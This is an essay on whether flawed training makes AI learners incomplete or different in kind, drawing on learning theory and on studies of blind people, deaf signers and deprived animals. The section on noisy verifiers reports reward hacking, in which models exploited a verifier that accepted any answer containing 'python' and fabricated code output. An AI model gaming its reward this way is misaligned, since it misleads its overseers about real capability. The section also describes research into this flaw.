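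Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning than AI models do. He allows that evolution may explain how well people see and move, and recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and coding are too new for evolution to explain why people learn them well, so he infers that people might "have just better machine learning, period". The inference has a gap, because people may learn mathematics by reusing older abilities for space, quantity and language. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

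Sutskever suggests that part of the human advantage may be a robust value function. A teenager learning to drive can sense how badly it is going without being told by an examiner. Sutskever links this sense to emotion, and recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever is unsure whether pretraining could give a model something equivalent.

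### Systems that stop learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) add that children switch between ways of learning depending on the situation. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what else the toy could do. AI developers usually separate these kinds of learning into training stages and decide the order themselves. A deployed model learns "essentially *nothing*", and people have to retrain it or build a new one if conditions change.

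Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set cannot fix this, because the world keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the data missed. They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each and which data to learn from. System A alone would have difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences, while System B alone would need an enormous number of attempts because so many actions are possible. They would use an outer process modelled on evolution to train System M and the starting states of the other two.

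The claim that a deployed model learns nothing is accurate only if learning means changing the weights. A model can use a new fact or notation that appears in its prompt, and some systems save notes for later sessions. Learning from a prompt seems to differ greatly from training. According to Patel, Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model stores roughly 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, but about 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token in its prompt. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. A person can turn what is in working memory into a lasting skill, but a deployed model cannot do this in its weights unless someone trains it further.

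### From a different process to a different result

The four accounts share an argument, although none of their authors states it in exactly this form:

1. The processes that produced animals and language models differ in their objectives, their data and their ways of learning.
2. Systems that come from such different processes work differently, make different errors or have different goals.
3. So language models differ from animals in at least some of these ways, even where both know the same things.
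4. More training of the same sort leaves the process as different as before.
5. Therefore more of the same training will not remove the difference.

The second premise is the weakest. Different processes can reach the same result, just as two people can reach the same proof after studying different textbooks. Sutton himself says that when a problem has only one solution, a network that solves it must find that one. He wouldn't call this generalisation, because he thinks generalisation occurs only when several solutions fit and the system finds a good one.

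A network with two weights shows the difference. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the right answer is always $3x_1$. In every training example $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so any weights that add up to 3 give perfect answers. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so weights that start at $(0,0)$ end at $(1.5,1.5)$, and weights that start at $(1,0)$ end at $(2,1)$. On a new case with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 4, while the right answer is 6. If training then includes examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, only $(3,0)$ fits all the data, and both networks will reach it with a suitable learning rate.

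The second premise is therefore more plausible where the training leaves several solutions open. Two systems that do arithmetic correctly have little room to disagree, but they could write very different programs for the same request, because many designs will run. Patel said that coding models were producing better designs over time, which looked to him like good generalisation. Sutton replied that nothing in gradient descent causes good generalisation, and that researchers adjust the system until it generalises well. In the two-weight example, gradient descent does tend towards solutions near its starting point, but this did not lead to the right rule. However, if researchers' adjustments can produce good generalisation, the present method does not rule it out.

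Karpathy's observations also give some support to the idea that different processes can produce similar results. He finds many surprising similarities between language models and people. He also compares the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to a piece of cortical tissue because the transformer can learn patterns in text, sound or video. These analogies are loose, and the internal representations of models and people could still differ.

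### How much of the gap is earlier experience?

People often support the second premise by comparing the *sample efficiency* of humans and machines, or how much data each needs to learn. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself.

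A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that such comparisons are mostly between an experienced person and an untrained network. The teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, movement and other people. A language model that has finished pretraining can also learn quickly, and often picks up a new notation from a single example.

The post's best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game to hide the visual cues players use to recognize things like ladders, keys and monsters. When they masked the main cues together, players took more than twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, and explored almost at random. A reinforcement learner on a related game was largely unaffected when the experimenters removed several of these cues, because it had never used them. Earlier knowledge therefore explains much of the human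 advantage in that game, but it does not explain the whole human advantage in every setting. Even the confused players still knew a good deal about space and objects.

The post also attributes part of the gap to the brain's size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the loss of language models with a formula of this form:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants. Increasing $N$ shrinks the middle term, so a larger model can reach the same loss with less data. The brain has an estimated 150 trillion synapses, many more than the number of weights even the largest models are thought to have. But the last term does not depend on $N$, so even an infinitely large model trained on little data would have a loss of at least $E+B/D^{\beta}$. By this formula, size can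 make up for only some of the missing data.

Other learning methods can narrow the gap further. EfficientZero V2 builds a model of a game and uses it to plan. On a standard set of Atari games, it beat the human baseline on average after about two hours of play, although it did badly at some games that require long exploration. The post's author thinks that language models lack this kind of learning and that the brain probably uses it, but denies that this difference between the learners explains most of the gap.

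Byrnes replied in the comments that imagined practice should count as practice. If AlphaZero needed 40 million games, he thought it mattered little whether most of them were played "in its head". He also questioned whether rich sensory experience explains human learning. By his rough recollection, vision provides more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind are just as capable except at tasks that depend on sight.

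Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's entire training data. He proposed instead that an existing general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours of driving practice with little instruction. He is confident that no current algorithm would learn to drive this way. The post's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, so they could both be right. If an algorithm passed Byrnes's test, the slow learning of today's systems would seem to come from a lack of experience. If it failed even with a brain-sized network, the problem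 would probably be the algorithm itself, because it would have had about as much experience as a teenager learning to drive.

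## The view that it depends on the flaw, and what learning theory proves

Some people think that poor training leaves a mind incomplete, others that it makes a different kind of mind, and both can point to real cases. On a third view, this is because different flaws have different effects. Some only slow learning, so the system ends up where it would have anyway. Some leave gaps that later training can fill. Others change what the system learns, and more training of the same kind only makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

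The best argument for this view comes from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can infer from given data. In simple settings, theorists can prove which flaws do lasting damage.

### A curve and a straight line

Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, and a learner gets many exact measurements, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the learner can represent any quadratic, $y=a+bx+cx^2$, it recovers $y=x^2$ exactly, because three different points are enough to fix a quadratic. It would recover the same law from values of $x$ between 1 and 2. Although its data cover only a small range, it correctly predicts that $y$ is 9 when $x$ is 3. If the measurements contained small random errors, it would need more data, especially to predict far outside that range, but it would still converge on the same curve.

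Another learner can represent only straight lines, $y=a+bx$. It looks for the line with the smallest average squared error,

$$E(a,b)=\int q(x)\,\big(x^2-a-bx\big)^2\,dx$$

where $q(x)$ describes how often each value of $x$ appears in the training data. The best line is $y=x-\tfrac16$ if $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and $y=3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ if it runs from 1 to 2. When $x$ is 3, the line from the lower range gives about 2.83 and the line from the upper range about 6.83. Within its own range, each line has an average squared error of only 1/180, so a test on new examples from that range would make either learner look good.

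The quadratic learner can reduce $E$ to zero with $y=x^2$, whatever $q$ is. The straight-line learner can't, so it must allow larger errors at some values of $x$ to get smaller ones at others, and $q$ determines which errors count most. The same missing data therefore do not harm the quadratic learner, but they change the law that the straight-line learner finds.

To apply the repair test, we give each straight-line learner the half of the range it missed. Both then fit $y=2x-\tfrac23$, the same line as a straight-line learner trained on the full range. They pass the test, so by that standard each was incomplete. But this line still doesn't match the true function, and for the learner that started between 0 and 1, the average squared error on that range has risen sixteenfold. More data cannot fix this, because the remaining fault is in the learner, which can only fit straight lines.

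### When every available hypothesis is false

Statisticians call a learner *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect*, worked out what happens when such a learner is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates these as data arrive. Berk proved that, under some technical conditions, the probability concentrates on whichever hypotheses give the data the highest log-probability on average. For a learner that predicts $y$ from $x$, the best hypothesis is

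$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $P$ is the source of the examples. If the straight-line learner treats departures from its line as bell-shaped noise of a fixed size, $\theta^*$ is the line with the smallest average squared error. A Bayesian version would become almost certain of $y=x-\tfrac16$ after one upbringing and almost certain of $y=3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ after the other.

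This happens because each example adds to every hypothesis's total log-probability, and the best hypothesis gains more on average than its rivals. Its lead grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the odds in its favour grow exponentially. The same process leads a learner to the true hypothesis if it has one and otherwise to the least inaccurate one, so the learner's growing certainty is not evidence that it is right.

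The result assumes that the examples come independently from an unchanging source, and that the prior does not rule out the best hypothesis. Two hypotheses can also tie for best. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. Each toss triples the odds in favor of one hypothesis or the other, so the learner becomes nearly certain of each in turn and never settles on either.

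Misspecification is less of a problem for large neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels. But when a learner is flexible, several rules may fit its data perfectly, as in the example of the network with two weights.

### When several rules fit perfectly

If every training example has $x=0$ or $x=1$, then $y=x$ and $y=x^2$ fit equally well. So does $y=x+c(x^2-x)$ for any number $c$, so even the quadratic learner cannot identify the true function. More examples at 0 and 1 would not help, but a single example at $x=2$ would, because $y=x$ predicts 2 and $y=x^2$ predicts 4.

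Bayes' rule shows why repetition is useless here. For two rules $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both rules predict every example equally well, the middle fraction is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The learner's inductive bias then determines which rule it favors.

Image networks pick up shortcuts from their training data. Suppose a network is learning to sort objects into two groups by shape, but every square in training is red and every circle is blue. Sorting by colour would work perfectly in training and on any test data with the same pairing. If a tester coloured the objects at random, sorting by shape would still score 100%, but sorting by colour would score about 50%. Two networks could learn different rules from this training, and both rules would fit the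 training data.

Adding some blue squares and red circles would repair the training data. A Bayesian learner that considers only the two exact rules would drop the colour rule at the first exception, but a neural network might not. If the exceptions make up 5% of its new training set, the colour rule still gets the other 95% right, and a network flexible enough to fit random labels could keep that rule and memorise the exceptions. An investigator would have to test the network on new objects in unusual colours to find out whether it had done this.

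### Random and malicious errors

Training data can also contain mistakes. Suppose each training example is a point on a graph, labelled "above" or "below" the curve $y=x^2$, and the learner has to find the curve from these labels. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) asked how a learner could cope when some labels are wrong. In their model, each label has the same probability $p < 1/2$ of being wrong, independently of the others.

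The true curve disagrees with these labels at a rate of $p$. A rival curve that misclassifies a share $e$ of the points disagrees at a rate of $p+(1-2p)e$. Noise shrinks the gap from $e$ to $(1-2p)e$, but the true curve still does better. The number of examples a learner needs to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap's size, so noise multiplies the data required by about $1/(1-2p)^2$. The table gives the figures for a rival curve that misclassifies 10% of the points.

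| Noise rate $p$ | Disagreement of the true curve | Disagreement of the rival | Data required, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |

Random noise below 50% therefore slows learning but does not change what is eventually learned. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) extends this conclusion to any corruption that can be undone, on average, by someone who knows how it works. Training with a corrected loss function then leads to the same best answer as clean data, but more slowly. Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find that answer in a reasonable time. For some rules, such as whether an odd number of switches in a hidden set are on, nobody has found a fast way to learn from noisy labels.

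Errors do more harm when an adversary chooses them. At a 5% rate, randomly flipped labels would raise the amount of data needed by only about 23%. If an adversary can replace 5% of the examples with any points and labels, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 5.3%, however many examples it gets. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the general limit: no learner can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ if the share of malicious examples is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more.

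A small example shows where the limit comes from. Of 1,000 examples, 950 are honest and the adversary controls 50. Only two curves are possible, and they give different labels to just one point. That point appears 50 times among the honest examples, labelled "above". The adversary adds 50 copies labelled "below", so the learner has 50 labels each way. If the other curve were true, an adversary could produce exactly the same data, so the learner can only guess. A wrong guess mislabels 50 in every 950 honest points, or 5.3%.

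More data from the same source would leave the labels evenly split. Adding clean data would help, because the limit depends on the adversary's share of the total data. If that share fell to 2.5%, the limit would fall to about 2.6%. The limit describes the worst case, so a learner may do better against a less cunning adversary.

Theorists still sort noise into "benign" and "adversarial" models, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) does, but many real mistakes fall between the two. If people tend to label points just above the true curve as "below", they aren't trying to mislead the learner, but it will still find a curve that is slightly too high, and more labels from the same people won't correct the error.

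### Noisy rewards in language models

Researchers have recently tested this distinction on rewards, which belong to the objective. In one common kind of post-training, a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a verifier that makes random errors. They measured its quality by $J$, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If it gives the opposite verdict with probability $p$, then $J=1-2p$, the same factor by which random noise shrinks the gap between two curves. In their simplified account of training, the share $b$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

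$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller $J$ makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. If $b$ starts at exactly 1, the model never produces a correct answer for the verifier to reward, so it stays ignorant even with a perfect verifier. The equation therefore allows for a delay, a change in what the model learns, and a gap. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code, its accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$, as they had predicted.

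Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the verifier that graded their answers either random errors or errors with a pattern. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a verifier that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. Accuracy stalled when the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left the models little to learn from.

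In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the worst result came from a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write Python-like code and made up its output. Their accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A model can learn to trigger an error only if the error is consistent rather than random, and each success makes the behaviour more common.

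Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But random errors can still do harm in practice. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with about 76% without noise. Another collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. The training method matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained with a 15% random error rate on each feature the verifier checked ended with a true reward of 0.68 with clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, and 0.08 without it.

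Developers who know a verifier's error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. One correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Models trained this way came close to models trained on clean rewards. No such formula would work for the "python" models, because the verifier's error rate rose as they learned to exploit it.

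These experiments suggest that the effect of a flaw doesn't depend only on which part of training is flawed. All of these errors were in the objective, but some only slowed learning while others destroyed the skill. Flaws in data vary in the same way. The effect also depends on whether the flaw forms a pattern the learner can pick up.

### An ideal learner with an unlucky prior

An agent's actions partly determine the data it learns from. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can trap even AIXI, an idealised learner that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In any such environment, it is not misspecified and always updates correctly.

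However, its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because environments with shorter programs get more weight and a program's length depends on the language. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct a *dogmatic prior*. It gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but where any departure from that policy leads to "hell", their term for zero reward forever.

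Imagine that an agent sets $x$ to 0, 1 or 2 on every turn and receives a reward of $x^2/4$. Its best choice is 2, which brings a reward of 1. Suppose that its prior gives a 99% probability to a world in which choosing anything except 1 leads to hell. Choosing 1 brings a reward of 0.25 per turn, while any other choice has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent chooses 1. That choice brings 0.25 in both the real world and the imaginary one, so the result never changes the 99% and the agent keeps choosing 1 forever.

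A wrong prior can do severe damage. In an example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI receives a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. With the wrong prior, it gets only a third of the digits right, although it could get half right by tossing a coin.

A system that only predicts avoids this problem because it receives the next digit whatever it predicted, so false hypotheses eventually fail. Changing the programming language changes its total number of errors by no more than a constant. A bad prior therefore only delays its learning, whereas it can permanently mislead a system that controls its own experience.

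Leike and Hutter regard their bad priors as unnatural, although they know of no successful definition of a natural one. They also give exceptions: the threat of hell can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and a far-sighted Bayesian agent learns to act well if it knows that it is in a certain class of environments without permanent traps. A more general remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed to do well eventually would have to try actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. The dogmatic agent would be right to avoid such actions if hell were real.

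Defenders of the learner argument could reply that AIXI with a dogmatic prior is not a sound learner, since the prior is part of the learner. That is fair, but it means that a perfect updating rule is not enough to make a learner sound. Bad experience could have the same effect as a bad prior, because a Bayesian learner's beliefs after one stage of experience are its prior for the next. The learner that Cannell's reader imagined, taught by harsh punishment never to adapt again, would be dogmatic in this way.

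The agent that always chooses 1 could not repair itself, but it would still pass the repair test because someone else could repair it easily. If someone forced it to choose 2 once, it would receive a reward of 1, which the imaginary world had ruled out. That result would reduce the 99% to zero.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent copes well with many changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate *causal model*. Such a model specifies what would happen if someone changed one thing or another. The result holds whatever the agent's architecture or training.

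A causal model contains more than correlations. Measurements of $x$ and $y$ would look the same whether $x$ determined $y$ or $y$ determined $x$. But if someone set $x$ to 2, $y$ would become 4 in the first case and stay the same in the second. An agent that had to predict $y$ after such a change would need to know which variable determined the other.

The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can accept a bet that pays $y$ or decline and receive 1. With probability $q$ someone sets $x$ to 2, and otherwise they set $y$ directly to 0. The agent knows $q$ but sees neither $x$ nor $y$. If it always chooses as well as possible, it starts accepting the bet when $q$ rises above 1/4. An observer who knows the payoffs can infer that setting $x$ to 2 makes $y$ equal to 4. Similar bets reveal the rest of the curve. Richens and Everitt give a general method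 for recovering a whole network of causes, including some that the agent never observes directly.

An agent that is slightly worse than optimal reveals a slightly less accurate model. If it may lose up to 0.1 on average compared with the best choice, it could switch anywhere between $q=0.225$ and $q=0.275$, so the observer would infer a value of $y$ between about 3.6 and 4.4. A learner that had settled on the line $y=x-\tfrac16$ would expect only about 1.83 when $x$ is 2, so it would decline the bet until $q$ reached about 0.55 and lose money by doing so.

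The result gives some support to the view that capable minds will be alike. Two agents that can both cope with a wide enough range of changes must agree on the causal facts that matter to their task, even if they learned in different ways. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To make good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Any AI system that does the job equally well must know this too.

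The theorem requires an agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and no real system has shown that it can. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the model. Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the environment that determines its reward. This assumption fits a forecaster better than a driver, although they expect the result to extend further. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If a learner cannot tell from the training data whether $x$ determines $y$ or the reverse, it will not reliably cope with changes to $x$.

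Two agents with the same causal model could still differ in their goals or internal representations. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate model can serve any goal that depends on the variables in it. Thomas (2025) notes in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that systems with different internal mechanisms can produce the same observable result under every intervention.

Later results point in the same direction. *General agents contain world models* (2025), also by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, considers new goals instead of new environments. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must contain a predictive model of its environment, while one that looks only a single step ahead need not. A follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims in its title that the original result holds "even under mediation", meaning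 when the agent's actions affect the environment. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that a system that classifies noisy observations optimally on enough tasks must encode the hidden quantities behind them. This guarantee requires some noise, so imperfect observations are not always a flaw.

The dogmatic agent is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem because it does not cope with changes. It would go on choosing 1 even if the best choice moved from 2 to 0. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent can update perfectly and still not be competent. Richens and Everitt showed that broad competence guarantees knowledge of causes. So to judge whether a system has a normal understanding of its world, it is better to test it under many changed conditions than to inspect its learning algorithm.

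All of these proofs also assume that the learner's capacity to learn stays fixed. A brain's capacity may change with age, so a person who gets the missing experience late may not learn from it as a child would.

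## People and animals raised without normal experience

Everyone in this dispute, from Byrnes to Sutskever, regards the human brain as well designed for learning. So if a healthy brain grows up in a bad environment and never becomes normal, none of them can attribute the result to its design.

Researchers cannot deprive children of normal experience on purpose, so most of the human evidence comes from cases of blindness, deafness and neglect. The effects depend on whether the child lacked an input or received a misleading one, and on how early the problem began and ended.

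### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think that "yellow" described their texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this idea by questioning 20 adults who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*). The participants ranked animals by size and height, picked the odd shape out of three, and sorted cards with animals' names into piles by shape, skin texture or colour.

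The researchers ranked the pairs of animals by how often each group put them in the same pile. Blind and sighted people's rankings matched at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. When sorting by colour, sighted people made piles of white animals, pink animals and so on, while blind people's piles showed no such groups.

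Colour was the easiest feature to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two, but their descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour, but they did not. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

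The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, as one might expect of mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the odd shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Blind people were also more likely to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%). Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

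The blind participants therefore made different errors from sighted people, but they reasoned in an ordinary way. Sighted people make similar inferences about things they can't see, such as an animal's insides. Someone who thinks hippos have fur has a good scheme but is missing an exception. A single sentence could supply it, though the experimenters didn't test this. The child with the misleading animal books had a scheme that was itself false. More than 30% of the blind participants judged shape, texture, size and height just as sighted people did, so people can learn these things without sight.

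Blind people's knowledge of colour has similar gaps. In experiments by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, 2021), only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the sighted ones did (Barratt, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, 2021). Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They made the same distinctions about invented objects from an imaginary island. The blind participants understood why things have the colours they do, even though they had missed some arbitrary facts.

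In people born blind, the occipital lobe, which processes vision in sighted people, responds to language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this may help them understand complicated sentences. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind people still develop brain networks specialised for living things. So a system can reach much the same knowledge with partly different inner workings.

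Blind people do so well partly because other senses and language carry much of the information that sight would provide. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind people used gestures to act out animals and large objects less often than sighted people did, but found no such difference for objects that people handle. A child who grows up without any language has no comparable substitute for it.

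### How deaf children in Nicaragua built a language

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Most had hearing families and communicated through *homesign*, a set of gestures that a deaf person invents at home. A school in Managua then brought them together. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, the school had 25 deaf students in 1974 and 251 by 1983. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading Spanish, but the children signed to each other on the bus and in the playground, as *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes. Over the following years they created Nicaraguan Sign Language.

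The first group of Nicaraguan pupils had no existing sign language to copy, and later groups learned from what the first had made. Ann Senghas and her colleagues tested how the language changed by asking people to describe events such as a character rolling down a hill. Hearing people usually show the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. The Nicaraguan signers often used one sign for rolling and another for going down, and later groups did so more than the first. They had broken the event into parts that they could recombine, like words in a sentence.

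Homesigners do this much less. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* summarises a study in which deaf Turkish homesigners merged the two elements in about half of their descriptions and left out the manner of movement in about another third. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) investigated the origins of another part of the grammar, the facial and body movements that mark questions. They compared 34 signers from three successive groups of pupils with 16 hearing Spanish speakers to find out whether these movements came from gestures that hearing Nicaraguans already used.

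These results favour the view that poor data leave a sound learner incomplete at worst, because the children ended up with more structure than they had been given. Even a child on his own can add structure. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* followed Julio, a Nicaraguan boy, from age 7 to 12. He rarely attended school and knew almost no Nicaraguan Sign Language, yet his own gestures began to show grammatical contrasts.

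Byrnes was right about what these children could create, but they needed one another to do it. No isolated child has built a whole language, and *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* attributes the Nicaraguan language to improvisation by individuals, interaction among signers, and learning by successive groups of pupils.

Growing up without a full language also affected how signers understood other people. In a standard test, a character puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. To predict where the character will look, you have to realise that the character has a false belief about where the toy is. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group of pupils did worse on such tests than younger signers, who had more signs for mental states. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned more of these signs and improved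 at the test. The groups were small, but these signers repaired a deficit as adults after missing the relevant experience as children. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, a study of adult homesigners, suggests that watching people interact is not enough to develop this ability.

### When the missing experience comes too late

The clearest cases of later experience failing to repair early deprivation come from experiments on kittens. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut and opened it two or three months later. The eye was nearly normal, but the kitten behaved as though blind in it, and very few cells in the visual cortex responded to it. The kitten recovered little even after months with both eyes open. Closing an adult cat's eye did not have this effect.

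Hubel and Wiesel found that kittens are most vulnerable to having an eye closed in their second month, when only a few days of closure can do damage. After about three months of age, closing an eye no longer does this damage. These early months are a *critical period*, a stage of learning in which a deficit leaves damage that later normal experience does not undo. Human infants have one too. If a cataract clouds one eye from birth and surgeons remove the cataract years later, vision in that eye can remain poor even though light then reaches the retina normally.

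Closing one eye does damage partly because the two eyes compete for connections in the cortex, and the open eye gains at the expense of the closed one. When Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes, more cells still responded to each eye than they had expected from their results with one eye closed. Mismatched input also does damage. In other kittens, Hubel and Wiesel cut an eye muscle so that the eyes pointed in different directions. Each eye received clear images, but the images no longer matched, and most of the cells that would normally have responded to both eyes came to respond to only one.

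This is evidence against one premise of the learner argument, that poor data do not alter the learner. The kitten's early experience changed its cortex, and by the time the kitten received the light it had missed, its cortex was less able to change again.

Still, a kitten that cannot use one eye does not seem to have a different kind of mind. It fails the repair test and its visual cortex is wired unusually, so it counts as different in its inner workings, but its behaviour mainly shows a loss. A failed repair can therefore mean either that a gap has become permanent or that the system does something a normal one would not.

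People who learn their first language late also have permanent gaps in it. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many used to begin learning a sign language only at school or later. In 1990, Elissa Newport reported on adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades but had started learning it at birth, between the ages of 4 and 6, or after 12. The late learners handled basic word order as well as the others but made more mistakes with complex verb forms.

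Rachel Mayberry compared people who had been deaf from birth with people who had heard and spoken normally before losing their hearing in childhood. Both groups started learning sign language at about the same age, but those who already had a spoken language did much better. The main problem for those deaf from birth was therefore the lack of any language early in life, rather than the age at which they started signing. Early experience with one language seems to help people learn another later, even when one is spoken and the other signed.

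The repair test gives a mixed result for these late learners. Decades of daily signing gave them a large vocabulary and ordinary word order, but not full command of the grammar. The Nicaraguan adults who learned to reason about false beliefs had experienced the same deprivation, so later experience can repair some of its effects and not others.

### Children in Romanian institutions

In the 1980s, many Romanian children lived in institutions with little food, stimulation or affection. Two long studies followed children who had spent their early lives in Romanian institutions. In one, researchers chose at random which children would receive better care. The other followed children adopted into British families.

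The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that it began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, who were 22 months old on average. A paediatrician had already excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually small or large head. The researchers then assigned the children to groups by drawing names from a hat. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* reports that 68 were assigned to foster care. The other 68 continued with their usual care, and 72 children who had always lived with their families served as a comparison.

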